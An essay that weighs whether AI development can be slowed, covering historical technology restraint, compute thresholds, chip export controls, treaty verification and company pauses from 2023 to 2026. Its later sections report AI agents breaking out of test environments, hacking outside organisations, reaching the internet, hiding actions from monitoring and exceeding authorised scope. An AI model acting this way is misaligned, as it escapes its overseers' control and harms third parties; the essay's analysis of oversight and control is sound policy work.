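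The decisions of smaller countries count against fatalism. Sweden stopped short of building a nuclear bomb, and South Africa dismantled its nuclear arsenal. Barnett and colleagues could reply that American protection substituted for a Swedish bomb, and that South Africa no longer needed its weapons once the war in Angola was ending. Both replies are plausible. But if we judge how decisive a weapon was only after seeing whether a country kept it, no country's choice could count against fatalism.

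A fair test would rely on what people believed beforehand. Kennedy's fear of 15 to 25 nuclear powers suggests that many informed people thought the bomb's advantages would be irresistible. By that standard, the claim that every capable country will adopt a decisive technology is false. Nobody has yet refuted the narrower claim that somebody will build it. A counterexample would be a technology that people knew how to build and agreed would be decisive, but left unbuilt for decades. Such a case would be hard to recognise because people seldom agree on the value of a machine that nobody has built, as the quarrel over the nuclear-powered bomber shows.

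### Five conditions for restraint

We can ask what the successes have in common instead of which cases count. Five conditions should make restraint easier: people have substitutes, they lose little advantage by holding back, they have already seen the harm, only a few suppliers can provide the technology, and outsiders can check compliance. The scores below are rough judgements, and a specialist could reasonably change several of them.

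| Case | Substitutes | Little advantage lost | Visible harm | Few suppliers | Checkable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Held for seven months |
| Editing future children's genes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Held, with one known breach |
| Human cloning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Held so far |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Held for two years |
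| Nuclear weapons, other countries | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly held |
| Nuclear weapons, great powers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Failed |
| Biological weapons, United States | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Held |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Failed |
| CFCs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Held, with some cheating |
| Nuclear power, United States | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slowed, partly by cost |
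| Strong encryption | No | No | No | No | No | Failed after nine years |

Barnett and colleagues are right that substitutes and competitive advantage matter. Restraint failed in both cases where people had no substitute and stood to lose a lot by holding back. Having few suppliers was not enough to produce restraint, since the great powers kept their bombs even though very few countries could make one. Biologists paused experiments over dangers that nobody had observed, so visible harm wasn't necessary for restraint.

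The two rows on biological weapons have identical scores but opposite results. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons too, but its scientists believed the Americans were cheating. Beliefs about rivals can therefore outweigh all five conditions.

### Why the success rate is unreliable

It is tempting to turn the table into a probability. But the answer depends on which cases we admit:

| Cases admitted | Restraint held | Rate | Plausible range |
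|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven, counting nuclear power as a success | 8 of 11 | 73% | 39–94% |
| Without nuclear power or successes shorter than 20 years | 4 of 7 | 57% | 18–90% |
| Only where holding back was costly, without nuclear power | 1 of 3 | 33% | 1–91% |
| The same, counting nuclear weapons once, as a failure | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–84% |

The second row counts the restraint on gene editing from 2012, when CRISPR made editing practical. The last column is a 95% confidence interval, which shows how far the true rate could be from the observed one through chance alone. The intervals are so wide that they overlap almost completely. A fatalist who cites the bottom row and an optimist who cites the top one could both be right about the history, but they can infer very little about the odds from it.

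Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent and drawn at random. Writers pick cases that are famous or that suit their argument. The cases also influenced one another, as when the researchers who opposed mirror life went back to Asilomar. Five conditions with three possible scores each can combine in 243 ways, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of them. Encryption failed on every condition, so we can't tell from it which one mattered.

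It is also hard to judge a campaign's effect within a single case. Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, estimated that protests raised the chance of Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons program by 1 to 15 percentage points, and of Germany phasing out nuclear power by 10 to 30. He spent only a few hours on each case and warns that he may have missed important factors.

### Why delay counts

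The historical record can show that people delayed a technology, but not that they gave it up permanently, because any restraint that has held until now might end next year. In 1956 Soviet officials postponed the test of a giant bomb because they were unsure of its effects, and two years later they ordered its parts dismantled. In 1959 a historian would have classed the project as abandoned. But the casing survived, and in 1961 Soviet scientists used it for the most powerful bomb ever tested.

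Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, treats delays as failures in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Harrison quotes his verdict that, in the long run, "none of it worked" when societies shut out new technologies. One of Suleyman's examples is the Ottoman Empire, which he says had no printing press until 1727. Jewish printers had in fact worked in Istanbul since the 1490s, but Muslims there did go without printed books in their own script for more than two centuries after Gutenberg. The delay was probably a great loss to them, but it was also a very large effect for people to have on a technology. Harrison asks how long the long run is, since a delay of a few years and one of 300 years both end in adoption.

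A delay of decades is enough to refute fatalism about control. It changes the world for people who live and die before it ends, and it can change what happens afterwards if people use the time to learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the choice to delay and finds that restraint today preserves the option of halting later if people discover that a technology is too dangerous to develop further.

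Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being worth 100 units and a 10% chance of doing 500 units of harm, and nobody can undo it once it is built. Building it now is worth 40 units on average. If ten years of research would reveal whether it is harmful, people could build it only if it was safe, which is worth 90 units on average. Even if each year of waiting reduces the value by 3%, about 66 units remain, so waiting is better. But if people learn nothing in those ten years, waiting reduces the original 40 units to about 29. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the value of a delay depends mostly on what people learn during it.

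People also learn by building things, so a pause gives up some of that knowledge. *Technology Speed Limits* judges that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. But hindsight is a weak guide here. In the example above, going ahead at once would cause no harm nine times out of ten, even though waiting was the better choice.

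## How AI development could be slowed, and where the means fail

People can learn from a delay only if somebody is able to bring one about. The five conditions from the historical cases give some idea of how hard that would be for AI. AI needs two rows, because training a frontier model is very different from copying one that somebody has already published:

| Activity | Substitutes | Little advantage lost | Visible harm | Few suppliers | Checkable |
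|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Copying and running a published model | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |

These scores are rough judgements too. Aguirre thinks weaker or narrower AI could provide nearly all the benefits people want, which would make it a good substitute. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, expects in a 2026 essay on restraint that the sacrifice would be larger than supporters of such plans hope. On visible harm, a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 discussed how AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests and hacked outside organisations, but nobody has yet seen harm on the scale that campaigners fear.

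The first row looks most like nuclear weapons among the great powers, and the second looks like strong encryption. Restraint failed in both cases, although we can't predict the outcome of a twelfth case from eleven others.

### Chips

AI chip production has other bottlenecks besides ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single package, which no other company can do at the same scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production if the tracking failed. The paper considers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national pride.

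Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but had found the buildings for only 15%. It relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could probably do much better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

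Export controls are the main way governments have tried to use this supply chain. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25% tariff and a cap on sales to China of half the number sold to American customers. By May 2026 officials had approved exports of 879,868 chips, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

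China then turned away many of the H200s because its government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong when Nvidia stopped shipments in November. A Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said that China had largely refused delivery before then. So for part of 2026, the Chinese government may have done more than the US government to keep H200s out of China.

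Chinese companies also got around the controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Other companies rented chips abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

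In November the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s provide, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains. Tencent's president said this "sets everyone back in China", but the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

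Controls on chipmaking machines have been harder to evade. China can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI processors with older ones. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that only about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs about twice as much silicon for each good chip. One analyst said Chinese chipmakers could not shrink their circuits further with their current tools.

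The controls have also helped SMIC's domestic suppliers. Chinese firms' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. The article argues that the Match Act, a bill to restrict sales of older machines too, would speed this up and cost Western toolmakers revenue that they spend on research. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December 2026 Congress was preparing to attach the bill and two others to its annual defence legislation. Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some foreign customers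 to install software that can track chips.

Export controls have mainly affected who has compute. They have probably slowed China, but they have not slowed the American companies at the frontier and were not meant to. They also show how much work enforcing a treaty would take, because a hidden training project could use the same smugglers and rented data centres that buyers use to evade the controls.

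### Rules on training

Regulators can estimate how much compute a company will use to train a model before there is a model to test. Some rules therefore apply only above a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes two examples. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. President Biden set an American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

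Both thresholds trigger duties but prohibit nothing. A licensing system would go further by requiring permission before each new step. Carlsmith suggests that companies should have to convince a neutral reviewer that the step is safe, much as aircraft makers do. A ban would prohibit training above a threshold.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has proposed ways to slow American companies without a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given capability are developed. It sets out four options, starting with the simplest:

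1. Companies pause. They must use all their compute to serve outside customers with existing models, which leaves none for training.
2. Companies divide their compute in fixed shares. At least 70% goes to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
3. Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
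4. Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum, such as 1% a month.

One problem with the second option is that safety research often makes models more capable too. AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety research would then be paying for work that also benefits its competitors. Auditors would need about as much access as employees have. They would also have to stop companies from getting customers to generate training data and send it back.

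The third option, requiring companies to use older models in their research, is meant to reduce the danger that each generation of models will speed up work on the next. If AI greatly accelerates research, the rule would slow companies a lot, but if it doesn't, they would lose little. People who doubt that AI research will ever accelerate out of control should therefore consider the rule a fairly small burden.

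AI Futures Project prefers the risk limit in principle, because it would slow companies only when slowing down made them safer. The suggested limit is still very high. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. AI Futures Project accepts such a figure because, in its example, racing at full speed would carry a 75% risk. Its numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure such risks accurately. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Shares of compute are cruder, but auditors could check them more easily.

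The group worked on these proposals for less than a week and calls them tentative. It recommends trials, beginning with a safety share of 5–20%. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, so it thinks domestic pacing could gain at most about a year.

### How a threshold wears away

A fixed compute threshold covers less each year because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁶/*r*ⁿ FLOP after *n* years.

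The table shows the result after three years. The last column gives the time that 750 H100s would need if each performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second. The new American rule on remote access applies at roughly the computing power of those 750 chips.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
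| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 21 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 18 days |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 26 minutes |

Estimates of how fast the compute needed falls vary widely. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that it halves every eight months, which is a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from 3 to 60 a year. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt to AI development, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize. A rate of 60 could hardly last for three years, but even a rate of 3 over that time would bring today's frontier within reach of a fairly small data centre.

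Carlsmith uses the eight-month figure to estimate how long a pause might last if someone ignored it. A rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

Algorithms may not improve at past rates during a pause. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so limiting compute may slow this progress too. But they can test many ideas on small models, and AI that does research could make progress faster than before. A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but each reduction would bring in more companies and more buildings to inspect.

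Training is also only one way to make AI more capable. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, or try many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a developer who uses enough compute at run time might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training for an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. It finds that no existing threshold imposes duties based on run-time compute. This gap is less serious if the extra reasoning needs a large data centre, because inspectors may be watching it anyway.

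The hardest problem is that trained models can be copied. Peter Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a dangerous ability followed the same pattern, keeping it on one company's servers would give everyone else only about four months to prepare. Limits on the leading models would eventually slow open models too, to the extent that open models are distilled from them.

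### Checking that a rival has stopped

A treaty would have to deal with all these problems even though the governments signing it distrust one another. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, inspectors would have to make sure that known data centres obey the rules, that new chips go only to known data centres, and that nobody has hidden a stock of old chips.

The first task is the easiest, because inspectors can switch off the power as a last resort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that governments could start physical inspections now. But few governments would want to switch off chips that earn money by serving customers, so inspectors need a way to tell whether a data centre is training a model or only running one. They might rerun a sample of the declared work, or monitor the traffic entering and leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually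 Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for recording that traffic in a way both sides could trust, but offers only a schematic design.

Inspectors are likely to fail first at finding hidden chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. By the same arithmetic as before, 10,000 H100s would need about ten months for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If training efficiency tripled each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 11 days. Developers could also spread a run across several small sites, although this is harder.

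AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both countries declare their data centres and pause training, then resume under a rule that makes companies publish their algorithms. If the deal collapsed, each could disable the other's new chips, either with kill switches or by attacking data centres placed in a third country, where an attack would be less likely to start a war.

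*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, reports his group's claim that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first inspection equipment would cost less than $10 billion. But the remaining 1% of 20 million chips is still 200,000, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that training a leading model in 2025 took just over 100,000. The 200,000 chips are probably scattered among many owners. Kokotajlo's group argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible while the open projects continue, but less so during a complete halt. Rodriguez and Cox also list verification devices and kits for limiting existing chips to running models among the things that engineers still have to build and test.

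Inspecting research would be harder still. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready for use. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so other governments might notice if a state recruited many of them for a secret project. Watching recruitment would no longer help if AI systems could do the research. Carlsmith compares the problem to the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

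### What restraint could cost

Carlsmith supports restraint but thinks its advocates should be more candid about its costs. He worries most that restraint could concentrate power. A domestic regulator could approve AI models without controlling them, just as an aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. But no neutral body exists to do this between rival countries. Governments might respond by merging their AI projects into one, or a single country might use military superiority to impose limits on the rest. Either could leave very few people in charge of the world's most powerful technology. Carlsmith also finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research frightening in itself.

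It would also be hard to restart development safely. Suppose an American company wanted an international body to approve its next model. The reviewers would need to see how the company planned to build it, and some of them might pass the details to China. The United States could share its methods openly instead, but it would then give up much of its lead. Governments could ban all further development, but Carlsmith thinks fewer would join an agreement that offered no way to resume. He also warns that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian countries, and thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss this risk.

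Delay is also dangerous because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. By that estimate, if safe superintelligence would remove those risks, another year's delay improves humanity's chances of survival only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily do this, since researchers would solve the easiest safety problems first, but he is less sure about decades. If an agreement to delay collapsed, countries could also be left with large stocks of chips to use all at once, which is why *AI 2040* includes a way to disable them.

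### How much time each means could buy

A company that pauses alone can do so only until its rivals catch up, which may take a few months. A law covering all American companies might allow a pause of several months to a year, and the United States could begin one without China's consent. Export controls could lengthen that period if they widen the American lead, but they would not slow the frontier unless the United States chose to use the extra time for a pause.

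Slowing AI by several years would probably take an agreement that includes the United States and China. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition limiting compute could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building an AI capable of ending the world. AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could delay AI by years and potentially decades. Decades seem much less likely, because algorithms would eventually improve until hidden clusters were enough to build dangerous AI. Governments could prevent this only by also restricting research, and nobody has shown how to verify such restrictions. All these estimates come from people who favour slowing AI in some circumstances, and no government has tested them.

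Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2040* should probably have shown serious domestic regulation before the deal with China. He now thinks a country that already restrains its own companies is more likely to get an agreement. Some preparations are more urgent than others. Peter Barnett thinks governments could still reverse a refusal to admit inspectors, but would find it difficult to recover chips once they had spread widely and almost impossible to undo the release of a dangerous model. A government unsure whether it will ever want to slow AI therefore has a reason to start tracking chips now, while most are still in large data centres.

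## What attempts to slow AI achieved between 2023 and 2026

Governments had set up almost no institutions or rules for overseeing AI when campaigners first asked AI companies to slow down. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including several of the best-known AI researchers, but no laboratory agreed to pause. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, also registered a new AI company, xAI, that March.

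The letter's failure supports the fatalist's second premise, that competition forces everyone to continue, but competition was not the only reason to ignore the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei would have had to pause his own company, so he has a motive to remember the idea as a bad one, though *Technology Speed Limits* reached a similar conclusion.

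### Promises to pause

Three leading companies later promised to pause under certain conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders reminded them of these promises in an August 2026 letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models grew faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta said it would stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of models with critical capabilities until it had strong safeguards.

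In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is one of the clearest examples of competitive pressure a fatalist could cite, because a company founded by people worried about AI now made its caution depend on what its rivals were doing.

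That August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It locked the model down and paused some of the work on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating on 1 September, and two days later the company began releasing a version that it says refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI can say that it kept its promise, since it added safeguards before the release, but it also judged for itself whether those safeguards were good enough.

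### What companies stopped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies paused some of their work, and the table includes these pauses and others from the same year. Pretraining is the first stage of training a model, and reinforcement learning is the later stage that rewards the model for completing tasks.

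| Company | What it stopped | How long | Reason given | Resumed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | Danger of cyberattacks | Yes |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in summer, for the training | Break-ins during tests | Yes, for the training |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's capabilities | Yes |
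| OpenAI | Training and tool-using work with its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A model reached the internet | Yes, after repairs |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Work on later models continued |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Better security and alignment | Not by early December |

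The August dates come from *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its summer pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The September pause is the best documented. It came after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and blocked internet access before resuming training. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so the pause also helped people outside OpenAI.

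Outsiders could check only part of this work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

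Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to begin. But on 26 October, the company had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. Lying to investors there can get a company into serious legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something.

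A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to the later stages anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither has inside information, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Calls for a slower pace

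Before most of these pauses, many of the people who build AI had asked for help slowing down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

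The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, so that people could use them later if needed. They did not ask for a pause. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, wrote that most signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that capabilities research at a frontier company was no longer rational for anyone, even if rivals carried on. In Grace's game, Irving's view would put the chance of catastrophe in the highest zone, where nobody should build.

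Fatalism was common among AI's builders even as they signed. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who described a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among them and said that some wanted an external force to stop them because they felt unable to stop themselves. That is a reason to think a law would meet less resistance inside the companies than their public competition suggests, though Teslo was reporting her impressions, not survey results.

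In September, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up work on the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown that a swarm of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given it. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace with government support, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI agreed to match it.

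On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a possible American law with five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model each time they start to train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
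3. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee, much as supervisors do in some banks.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later frontier models. This limits recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
5. An agency paces the frontier by blocking models above set levels of capability unless safety has improved to match.

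Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the rules would apply only to frontier companies and that Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. He prefers them to limits on compute. He describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Besides delaying pretraining, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research into making future models more capable.

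Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks people can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and he wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an agreement with China.

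A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raising the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each level. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they said OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence altogether than build it and have people lose control of the future.

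OpenAI wants to set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the logarithm of perplexity for several models on OpenAI's test data, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the logarithm fell below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.2, so a small change in perplexity can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

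OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies could base shared limits on perplexity figures. But each company calculates perplexity differently, and the measure does not capture improvements from later training. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their proposal relies on an agreement between companies, while Amodei wants Congress to make the rules compulsory.

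### A voluntary accord and a few laws

President Trump has supported voluntary safeguards but refused to slow AI down. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. The Associated Press reported at about the same time that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. He had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier for fear of losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026).

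The binding laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois passed a third such law, SB 315, in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic supported all three but now thinks transparency is not enough. He wants an agency that can block dangerous models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

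A fine of $1 million would hardly worry the largest developers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares in November, about 81,000 times that amount. The laws may still matter by giving journalists, investors and legislators information they can act on.

The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and lets the European Commission fine them or order them to withdraw a model from the European market, but these powers do not limit training. The EU has also delayed some of its rules. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, would now begin in December 2027 and August 2028.

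None of these laws required the pauses in the table. The prospect of stricter laws may have had some influence, since Sanders threatened legislation in August and has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

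### What six weeks is worth

A simple way to estimate the effect of a pause is to assume that all progress stops and then resumes at its old rate. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a six-week pause would leave it about 1.7 points (15 × 6/52) lower than it would otherwise have been.

METR instead measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Several recent estimates suggest that this length doubles about every four months. If so, it grows by about 27% in six weeks (2^(42/122) ≈ 1.27). With six weeks' less progress, a model that could have handled ten-hour tasks would handle tasks of just under eight hours.

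| Length of a complete stop | Index points lost | Increase in task length missed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.5 | 6% |
| Two weeks | 0.6 | 8% |
| Six weeks | 1.7 | 27% |
| Four months | 5.0 | 100% |

These figures are upper limits for the actual pauses, assuming progress would otherwise have continued at its usual rate. Each company stopped only some of its work, and its rivals continued. If Anthropic makes no progress for six weeks while OpenAI carries on, the world's best model may be just as good as it would have been anyway. Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos affected customers more than research, because a company can use a model internally before releasing it.

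Lifland's group modeled a six-week delay to one pretraining run while other research continued. They estimated that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which is 5–7% of the 42 days, or about a tenth of an index point. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this setback.

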